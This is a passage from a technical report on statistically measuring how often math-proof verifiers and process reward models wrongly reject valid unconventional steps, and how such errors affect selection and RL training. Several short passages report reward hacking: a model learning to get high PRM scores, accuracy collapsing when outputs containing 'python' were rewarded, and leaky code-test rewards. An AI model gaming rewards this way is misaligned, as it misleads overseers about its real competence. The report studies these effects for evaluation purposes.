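where V is the variance between items in their chance of rejection and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs reduce only the second part. For a self-consistency of 76.8%, W is 0.232/3, or 0.077. If the verifier rejects 30% of the solutions, V + W is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so V is about 0.133.

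| Runs per solution | V + W/K | Equivalent increase in problems with one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | none |
| 3 | 0.158 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.148 | 42% |
| Unlimited | 0.133 | 58% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs, so three to five seem enough for a critic. Certifying another unconventional solution takes far more work than running a model again, so those few runs are worthwhile. The self-consistency figure comes from a mixture of correct and flawed proofs, so the tester should recalculate W from the actual test. A PRM normally gives the same score every time, so it needs only one run.

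The tester then has to decide how to combine the runs. Suppose a verifier rejects a valid step in 40% of runs. Averaging the verdicts adds 0.4 to the number of false negatives and estimates the FNR of a single run. A majority vote over many runs adds 0 and estimates the FNR of a voting system. Both estimates are legitimate, but the tester should report the one that matches how people will use the verifier.

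Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero removes much of the variation between runs, but Miller advises against doing this just to get cleaner statistics, because it can change the average. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. If we treat this as a verifier's chance of accepting valid steps, the FNR is 33% with normal sampling. At temperature zero it falls to 25%, because every step with more than a 50% chance of acceptance always passes.

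Voting also doesn't necessarily make a verifier more accurate. Pandit and colleagues combined up to 16 low-effort outputs from gpt-oss-20B by majority vote, and its balanced F1 barely changed. A single high-effort output raised it from 59.69 to 70.93. Naik and colleagues found that repeating one prompt 12 times gave less consistent verdicts than 12 calls with varied prompts. When a model's verdict on a proof is uncertain, repeating the same prompt tends to leave the vote close to the cutoff, so the result can easily flip the next time.

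### Two hundred pairs worked through

Suppose the test has 200 problems, each with two valid solutions, one standard and one unconventional, and the verifier gives a single verdict on each solution.

| | Unconventional accepted | Unconventional rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accepted | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Standard rejected | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The unit here is the whole solution, so the FNR is the solution-level rejection rate. It is 30/200, or 15%, for standard solutions and 60/200, or 30%, for unconventional ones. The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n items is

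p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The intervals are about 10% to 20% for standard solutions and 24% to 36% for unconventional ones. The Wilson interval is more accurate for small samples or rates close to 0%, and most statistical software can calculate it.

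The gap is 15 percentage points. To find its interval, give each pair +1 if the verifier rejected only the unconventional solution, −1 if it rejected only the standard one, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap. If b is the number of pairs with +1 and c the number with −1, then

gap = (b − c)/n = (40 − 10)/200 = 0.15

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(50 − 4.5)/200 = 0.034

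The 95% interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about 8 to 22 percentage points. If the tester treated the solutions as two separate groups instead of pairs, the standard error would be 0.041 and the interval about 7 to 23 points. Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Pairing helps more when the verifier tends to reject both solutions to the same problem, because it cancels out the difficulty they share.

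McNemar's test checks whether a gap this large could easily arise by chance. If the method made no difference, a pair with exactly one rejection would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The 50 such pairs should then split roughly 25 to 25, and they actually split 40 to 10. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30²/50 = 18

At the usual 5% significance level, a statistic above 3.84 counts as evidence of a difference. A value of 18 or more would occur about twice in 100,000 tests if there were no real difference. The statistic ignores the 150 pairs with matching verdicts, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. A split of 40 to 10 among 2,000 pairs would also give 18, but the gap would be only 1.5 percentage points.

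When few pairs have exactly one rejection, the choice of test matters more. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions and recommend against two common ones, the exact conditional test and the version with a continuity correction, because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which in 9,595 scenarios never exceeded its 5% limit on false alarms. With X as the number of heads in b + c coin tosses and m as the smaller of b and c,

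mid-p = 2 × P(X ≤ m) − P(X = m)

For a pilot with seven pairs one way and one the other, the recommended test gives p = 2 × 9/256 − 8/256 = 0.039, and the exact test gives p = 0.070. The result would therefore be significant at the 5% level only under the recommended test.

Testing ten verifiers on three kinds of unconventional step takes 30 comparisons. Even if there were no gaps, 1.5 of these would on average look significant by chance at the 0.05 level. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison, including those the tester might prefer to leave out.

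### Steps from the same solution

The formulas above assume that the pairs are independent. Steps within a solution are not independent, because a verifier can reject several of them for the same reason.

Suppose a test has 20 solutions of ten steps each, and the verifier rejects every step of four solutions and none of the others. The FNR is 40/200, or 20%. Treating the 200 steps as independent gives an interval of about 14% to 26%. But there are only 20 independent observations, which give an interval of about 2% to 38%.

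Real data usually fall somewhere between complete dependence and none. Miller's clustered standard error covers the whole range. In the notation used here, it is

√( Σ over solutions of (rejected steps − FNR × number of steps)² ) / total steps

In the example, the four rejected solutions contribute (10 − 2)² = 64 each, and the other 16 contribute (0 − 2)² = 4 each. The total is 320, so the standard error is √320/200 = 0.089, the same as for 20 independent observations. In Miller's data, the correct standard error for a reading test with many questions per passage was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

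A complete test has several more sources of dependence, because each problem comes with two methods, two wordings, flawed versions and repeated runs. Resampling by problem, a form of bootstrapping, handles them all together:

1. Draw 200 problems at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some problems will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, keep everything that belongs to it, including all steps, versions and runs.
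3. Recalculate the FNR for both groups and the gap between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but here it means the tester doesn't have to derive a separate formula for every rate and curve. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

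Even separate problems may not be independent. If 60 of the 200 unconventional solutions use matrices, a verifier's tendency to reject matrix steps could account for most of the gap. To draw conclusions about unconventional techniques in general, the tester should group the problems by technique and resample the groups. This will often give a much wider interval. With only a handful of techniques, the interval will be unreliable, so the tester should instead list the FNR for each technique and limit the conclusion to those techniques.

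### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs depends on the gap the tester wants to detect and on how often the verifier rejects exactly one solution in a pair. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level,

n ≈ 7.84 × s / d²

where s is the share of pairs with exactly one rejection and d is the gap. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. In the worked example, s was 25%, made up of 20% one way and 5% the other. The table shows what happens for smaller gaps if s stays at 25%, and if it shrinks with the gap because the 5% stays the same.

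| Gap | Pairs needed if s stays at 25% | Pairs needed if s is 5% + 5% + gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 90 | 90 |
| 10 points | 200 | 160 |
| 5 points | 780 | 470 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 1,130 |

A carefully built test can detect gaps of 10 points or more, but detecting a gap of 3 points takes over 1,000 certified pairs, which few projects could collect. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of s. *evalci* also has a sample-size calculator that can simulate items whose results are correlated. Adding more steps from the same solutions helps much less than adding problems, for the reasons above.

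A test with no rejections needs a different calculation, because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no rejections in n independent solutions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Rates up to about 3/n are therefore still plausible.

PRMBench's multi-solution subset has 165 solutions, so a verifier that accepts them all could still have a solution-level rejection rate of about 1.8%. For the models tested on only about ten of those solutions, a perfect score is compatible with a rate of about 26% (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for samples this small). Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 300 solutions with no rejections. The steps are not independent, so using the subset's roughly 2,300 steps as n would wrongly give an upper limit of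 0.13%.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Some items that experts certified as valid will turn out to be invalid, and a good verifier should reject those. If e is the share of supposedly valid items that are invalid, the observed rejection rate is a mixture:

observed = (1 − e) × FNR + e × TNR

Rearranging gives

FNR = (observed − e × TNR) / (1 − e)

Suppose the verifier rejected 30% of the unconventional solutions and its TNR is 80%. If 5% of the solutions are invalid, the FNR is (0.30 − 0.04)/0.95, or 27%. If 15% are invalid, it is (0.30 − 0.12)/0.85, or 21%.

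Unequal label error can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a verifier has a true FNR of 15% for both groups and rejects 80% of invalid solutions. If every standard solution is labelled correctly but 15% of the unconventional ones are invalid, the observed rate for unconventional solutions would be 0.85 × 15% + 0.15 × 80%, or about 25%, and the verifier would appear to have a 10-point bias against them. This is a realistic risk because unusual arguments are harder for experts to check. To explain the whole 15-point gap in the worked example, about 23% of the unconventional solutions would have to be invalid. That error rate would be very high after careful certification, but it could easily occur in a test set checked only by final answers.

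To estimate e, the tester can ask new experts to recheck a random sample from each group without seeing the verifier's verdicts. If they find five invalid solutions among 100 unconventional ones, e is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. As e rises across that range, the corrected FNR in the example falls from 29% to 24%, before counting any other uncertainty. Rechecking only rejected solutions would exaggerate e.

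Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same algebra to estimate how many of a model's answers are correct from an imperfect judge's verdicts. Their intervals include the uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates, and an interval on a corrected FNR should also include the uncertainty in e and TNR. A simple way to do this is to resample the rechecked solutions and the flawed counterparts along with the main test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can be unstable when the sample used for the correction is small.

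TNR is the weakest part of the correction. The flawed counterparts give an estimate, but errors that got past several experts are probably harder to spot than planted ones. If the verifier catches only 50% of such errors, correcting for 15% label error lowers the FNR to 26% instead of 21%. If it catches only 30%, the correction has no effect, because the verifier rejects the invalid solutions no more often than the rest. Showing the corrected FNR for several values of e and TNR is therefore better than replacing the observed rate with a single corrected one. The formula also can't account for valid solutions that the experts wrongly excluded.

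### What to report

- The exact version of the verifier, the prompt, the reasoning effort, the sampling temperature and any reference solution it received
- How the tester split solutions into steps, and whether the prompt told the verifier to reject steps that build on earlier errors
- The threshold or voting rule, the separate data used to choose it, and the full curves of FNR against FPR for standard and unconventional steps
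- The number of runs per item, how the tester combined them, the verifier's self-consistency, and the number of missing or malformed verdicts
- The number of problems, solutions and steps in each group, and the number of different techniques
- The step-level FNR and the solution-level rejection rate for each group, with 95% intervals from resampling by problem
- All four counts in the paired table, the gap with its interval, and the version of McNemar's test, along with any correction for multiple comparisons
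- The FPR on the flawed counterparts for each method, with its interval
- The estimated share of wrong labels in each group, how many items experts rechecked, and the FNR with and without the correction
- The individual verdicts, so that others can recalculate the rates with a different threshold or standard of justification

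## Judging whether a measured rate is acceptable

Whether a false-negative rate is acceptable depends on why the verifier rejects valid steps and what happens when it does. A 15% false-negative rate on unconventional steps may do little harm if the verifier only helps pick one solution out of 50, but the same rate can change how a model reasons if the verdicts serve as rewards in training.

### Finding out why the verifier rejects a step

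The first thing to check is whether the rejected work is really valid. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reviewed olympiad proofs that human graders had given full marks but a verifier had rejected. They sorted the verifiers' objections by hand.

| Verifier | Found a critical error | Found a minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
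| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of Gemini's objections were right and the graders were wrong, while nearly all of Qwen's objections were unfounded. The reviewers read each objection before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Still, an expert should re-examine a strong verifier's rejections before anyone counts them as mistakes.

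Most of the remaining rejections fall into four groups, based on the reason in the critic's output. The objections below are invented and concern the earlier matrix solution.

| Stated reason | Possible objection | Comparison that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of error | "The last entry of M³ should be 4." | The verifier makes such claims about as often on standard counterparts with similar calculations, so the method is not the cause. |
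| Demand for more justification | "The solution does not prove that the eigenvalues are the roots." | The verifier accepts the step after the tester adds the missing argument. |
| Failure to follow the method | "A matrix identity says nothing about a number." | The verifier can tell valid standard solutions from flawed ones, but not valid matrix solutions from flawed ones. |
| Preference for the usual route | "The solution should substitute x² = x + 1." | The verifier catches most flawed matrix solutions but also rejects many valid ones, in both wordings and with every gap filled. |

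The comparisons are necessary because a critic's stated reason may not be the real cause, and a PRM that outputs only scores provides no reason. They also require many items because a single rejection could have several explanations. Whoever sorts the comments should not know which solutions the tester classified as unconventional.

Different verifiers are likely to need different remedies. In Kong and colleagues' study, excessive strictness explained almost all of GPT-5.5's rejections of valid proofs. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs, five of them because of a mismatch in interpretation. A clearer rule about justification might help GPT-5.5 but would do little for a verifier that has misread the proof.

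### Choosing among finished solutions

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that false negatives matter less than false positives. Rejecting a correct step mainly makes a model explore more, whereas accepting a flawed one can misdirect a search or reward bad reasoning in training.

The paper proves a version of this for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the user picks one that the verifier accepts. Let p be the share of the model's solutions that are correct. As N grows, the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches

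p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If the FPR is zero, this limit equals 1 for any TPR above zero, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. When p is 10%, reaching a 95% chance of accepting at least one correct solution takes 30 samples if the FNR is 3% and 49 if it is 40%. If the FPR is above zero, the limit stays below 1 however many samples the model generates.

That asymmetry is real, but the proof sets one error rate to zero at a time. When both are above zero, false negatives lower the limit too. With p at 30% and an FPR of 20%, raising the FNR from 3% to 40% lowers the limit from 68% to 56%. For a given p, the limit depends only on the ratio of FPR to TPR, so halving the TPR lowers it as much as doubling the FPR.

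By this measure, the paper's proposed training method looks worthwhile on PRMBench. It cut a PRM's FPR from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the FNR from 4.3% to 12.7%, so the ratio of FPR to TPR fell from 0.72 to 0.54. The paper calls the rise in FNR marginal but acknowledges the trade-off as a limitation.

The results on ProcessBench are less favourable. After three rounds of training, the share of correct OlympiadBench solutions that the PRM rejected rose from 14.5% to 27.4%, while the share of errors it located rose only from 54.6% to 58.5%. (The table's column labels appear to be swapped, since the text describes a falling TPR and the column that falls is headed TNR.)

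The formula also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct solution. If a model can solve a problem by both the usual route and an unusual one, rejecting the unusual one does little harm because the usual one will probably pass. The harm is greater when the model can complete only the unusual route. If the verifier always rejects that route, extra samples don't help.

Verifiers may reject correct solutions more often on hard problems, where correct solutions are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

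### Guiding a search and screening work for people

In a guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions and the model continues only the most promising ones. A false rejection then removes both the rejected step and every step that would have followed it. If the search drops a solution at its first rejection and the verifier always rejects the unexplained matrix in step 1, the search never completes the matrix solution, even if the verifier would have accepted steps 2 to 9.

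The FNR on opening steps therefore deserves separate attention for this use. Keeping more partial solutions would reduce the loss but require more computation.

When a verifier screens work for human review, the consequences of wrong rejections depend on whether anyone reads the rejected work. Suppose a batch contains 40 valid unconventional solutions and the verifier rejects 12 of them (30%). If people read every rejection, those 12 take 18 hours of expert time, at the 90 minutes that Hard2Verify's annotators averaged for a first grading. If nobody reads the rejections, the 12 valid solutions are lost without anyone knowing. Reading a random sample of the rejections would at least give an estimate of how many valid solutions were lost.

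### Rewarding a model in training

Suppose correct standard solutions earn a reward 97% of the time and correct unconventional ones 60% of the time. Training then favours the standard ones. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several solutions to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. It makes solutions above the average more likely and tends to make those below it less likely.

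The same verifier can therefore encourage an unconventional method early in training and discourage it later. The table assumes that wrong solutions earn a reward 30% of the time.

| Stage of training | Standard and correct | Unconventional and correct | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.38 |
| Late | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.73 |

An unconventional correct solution earns 0.60 on average at both stages. This is well above the early average but below the late one, so a model that has become good at the usual method would start to unlearn the unconventional one.

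Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how verifier errors affect this kind of training. A correct solution earns a reward with probability 1 − FNR and an incorrect one with probability FPR, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, but the sign of J determines whether learning moves in the right direction. If J is above zero, wrong solutions gradually disappear, and verifier errors only slow learning. At a J of 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. If J is below zero, wrong solutions replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a small model to write Python programs with artificial verifier errors.

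Their analysis uses one FNR for all correct solutions. Calculating J separately for each method is a natural extension, but they did not test it. With the figures above, J is 1 − 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.67 for standard solutions and 1 − 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.30 for unconventional ones. If the FNR on a method exceeded 70%, its J would be negative, and correct solutions using it would earn less on average than wrong ones. The overall J could still look acceptable if few solutions used that method.

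If a model uses fewer methods after training, false rejections may not be the cause. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model of GRPO, the correct method that was most common at the start displaces the other correct methods, even with a perfect verifier. To isolate the effect of false rejections, a tester would need to train a second copy of the model with an accurate verifier and compare how quickly the rare methods disappear.

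In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the closest experimental evidence. They trained models on decimal addition and subtraction with a verifier that rejected correct answers written in one common format. The models stopped using that format, then reached almost the same accuracy as models trained with an accurate verifier. When the verifier instead rewarded any output containing "python", correct or not, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

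These results support the view that false positives are a greater danger to accuracy than false negatives. They also show that accuracy can recover after a model stops using a valid way of answering. Losing a format does no harm in arithmetic, because the model can write any sum in another format. Losing a mathematical technique could matter more, since the model may be unable to solve some problems without it. Gupta and Joshi describe a plateau in the same line of experiments when the false negatives covered a whole domain.

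Even ordinary false negatives can do lasting harm when the training budget is limited. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a model scored 51.82 after training with a rule-based checker and 54.46 when the researchers repaired the checker's false negatives. They also report that, in Rad and colleagues' experiments at a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

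A good average can also hide concentrated false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with code tests that let some bad programs through. The average effect looked harmless, but the rewards given to programs with real bugs were concentrated on particular tasks.

### Short, cautious answers under step rewards

Step-level rewards can also make a model more conservative. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trained a model to solve problems that combine text and images. The researchers compared ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, with two versions that also used a PRM's scores. One added the average step score to the reward, and the other rewarded each step separately. Both versions led to shorter answers with fewer steps and scored lower than ordinary GRPO on 500 test problems.

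The researchers trace the short answers to the PRM's training labels. Steps after a first error rarely lead to a correct answer, so the PRM learned to give later steps low scores whether or not they followed an error. A model can avoid these low scores by stopping sooner and relying on simpler patterns.

This is evidence that step rewards can discourage long reasoning, and unconventional solutions are often long. But the study did not classify solutions by method or measure how often the PRM rejected valid steps, so the answers may have become shorter without any change in technique. The researchers also attribute part of the lost accuracy to the model learning to get high scores from the PRM, which is a false-positive problem.

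They stopped adding up the scores and looked only for sharp drops between one step and the next. A solution with a correct answer gets the full reward unless the PRM's score falls by more than a set proportion, in which case it gets a smaller one. The resulting model outperformed ordinary GRPO. However, a valid but surprising step could also cause such a drop. If the score fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when a solution introduced a matrix, that 44% fall could trigger the penalty even though the solution was correct.

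### What stricter checking does to valid work

Pessimistic verification runs several checks and rejects a solution if any finds an error. Five independent checks that each reject 10% of valid solutions will together reject 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of them.

Measured losses are much smaller. Huang and colleagues tested a version that checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 300 olympiad proofs, the FNR rose from 7.7% to 14.3%, while the FPR fell from about 32% (calculated from the published F1) to 15.8%. Balanced F1 rose from 0.780 to 0.849. In best-of-N selection with 30% correct solutions, the accuracy limit given by the earlier formula rises from 55% to 70%. The true loss of valid work is probably smaller than the FNR suggests, because half of the GPT-5-mini rejections they reviewed had found critical errors.

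Kong and colleagues found an even better trade-off on 94 held-out proofs. Requiring eight runs to agree cut their verifier's FPR from 23.0% to 15.0%, while the FNR rose only from 18.6% to 20.6%. If the runs' errors had been independent, the FNR would have risen to 81%, so the runs must have rejected mostly the same valid proofs. This overlap limits the rise in FNR, but it also means that resubmitting one of those proofs is unlikely to help. Neither study reports whether unconventional proofs were more likely to be rejected this way.

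Stricter checking can also improve solutions. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview revise its proofs until the verifier accepted them. The model's score on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad rose from 13 to 22 out of 42. On one problem, though, it fell from 6 to 4, and on another set of problems the researchers saw the model spoil correct solutions while revising them. A false negative in this kind of loop can therefore lead the model to replace a valid solution with an invalid one.

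*MaxProof* describes how the AI company MiniMax trained a model to write proofs. MiniMax deliberately chose strict grading, prioritizing the suppression of false positives even if false negatives increased. Three differently configured verifiers scored each proof, and the lowest score was used as the reward. In an earlier attempt with a single verifier, the share of proofs that the verifier scored highly but an independent scorer rated poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0% during training, and the proofs nearly tripled in length.

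That is a good reason to worry about false positives, but using the lowest score also lets any single verifier reject an unusual method. Some of MiniMax's verifiers use marking schemes, so a valid alternative could lose its reward because one of them follows the scheme too closely. MiniMax rewrites proofs in a uniform style before scoring them, which should reduce rejections caused by wording. It also limits how much the most common techniques dominate the training problems, which may help too.

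### Testing a remedy

The fix should depend on why the verifier rejects valid reasoning. If it requires too much justification, the obvious first attempt is a prompt that sets a clearer standard, but this may not be enough. Huang and colleagues prompted verifiers to accept solutions with only minor, easily fixed errors, yet nine of the 20 GPT-5 rejections they reviewed concerned minor errors.

If the verifier can't follow a method, adding more valid examples to its training data may help. When Kong and colleagues added repaired proofs to their verifier's training data, the FNR fell from 43.2% to 18.6% and the FPR rose from 20.2% to 23.0%. The large drop in FNR for a small rise in FPR is encouraging, although they did not measure these changes separately for unconventional proofs.

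One can test a remedy by running the old and new verifiers on the same paired items and comparing all four rates. The figures below are invented.

| | Current verifier | Remedy A | Remedy B | Remedy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, standard | 4% | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| FNR, unconventional | 16% | 6% | 7% | 16% |
| FPR, standard | 30% | 42% | 30% | 26% |
| FPR, unconventional | 40% | 65% | 41% | 38% |

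Remedy A has the lowest FNR on unconventional steps, but it achieves this by accepting many more flawed counterparts, and a more lenient threshold could do the same. Remedy C almost closes the gap between the two methods by rejecting more valid standard steps, which doesn't help anyone who uses unconventional ones. Only remedy B makes the verifier better at judging unconventional steps without making it worse at judging standard ones.

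Another useful measure is the number of items on which the verifier accepts the valid version and rejects the flawed one. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. If a remedy makes the verifier accept a valid version it used to reject, but also makes it start accepting the flawed one, the number doesn't rise.

The tester should decide beforehand how large an increase in FPR would be tolerable. Suppose the limit is five percentage points and the test has 200 items. Under remedy B, the verifier newly accepts 11 flawed unconventional counterparts and newly rejects nine, so the FPR rises by one point. The paired formula used earlier for the gap gives a 95% interval from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 5.4. The increase is not statistically significant, but it could still exceed the limit, so the tester would need a larger test before calling the remedy safe.

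When the verifier rejects a flawed counterpart, somebody should check that it found the planted flaw. When Kong and colleagues scored their verifiers on the explanation as well as the verdict, the TNR was an average of 12.3 points lower than when they scored the verdict alone, so a fair number of correct rejections came with poor explanations. Without this check, a remedy could appear to preserve error detection while the verifier rejects flawed matrix solutions just for containing a matrix.

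A remedy should be tested on different items from those used to design it, and some techniques should appear only in the test. Otherwise a verifier trained on valid matrix solutions might pass just because it accepts matrix solutions more readily, without improving on generating functions or any other unfamiliar method.

If the verifier supplies rewards, testing also has to continue during training, because the model's solutions change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Testers should also sort those outputs by technique. If the model has stopped using a method that the verifier often rejects, the overall false negative rate will fall even though the verifier has not improved.
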